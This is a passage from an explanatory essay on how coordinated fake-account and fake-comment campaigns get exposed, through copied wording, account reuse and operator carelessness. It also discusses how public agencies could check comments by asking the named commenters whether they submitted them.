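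Copied wording still exposes some campaigns on social media. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 apparent fake accounts that posted in support of the chipmaker Nvidia. Six of them made the same point in nearly the same words, and one account posted the same reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and was trying to find out who was behind them.

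The network also promoted other causes, including one side in Sudan's civil war, and appears to have worked for various clients for years. Network detectors look for this kind of account reuse. The network reused accounts even though opening a new one is much easier on these platforms than on an app store, perhaps because an established account is more convincing. Model Republic doesn't establish that AI wrote the posts, but the evidence of reuse doesn't depend on who wrote them.

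These cases over-represent careless operators. In one, someone sent thank-you emails to people who had never agreed to comment. In another, Doublespeed left its systems open to a hacker, more than once according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. An operator who secured its systems, varied its wording and kept its accounts apart would be less likely to appear in a news report. So although the cases show which signals have exposed campaigns, we can't tell from them how often those signals fail.

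Public agencies can inexpensively check comments by asking the supposed commenters whether they submitted them, which works whatever software wrote the comments. Suppose 5% of the comments on a proposal use the names of people who never agreed to them. If 60 randomly chosen people reply honestly, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will deny having commented. Agencies would need more replies to estimate how common the problem is, and the people who ignore the message may differ from those who answer. An operator who invents the commenters and controls their email addresses can also defeat the check by confirming every comment.
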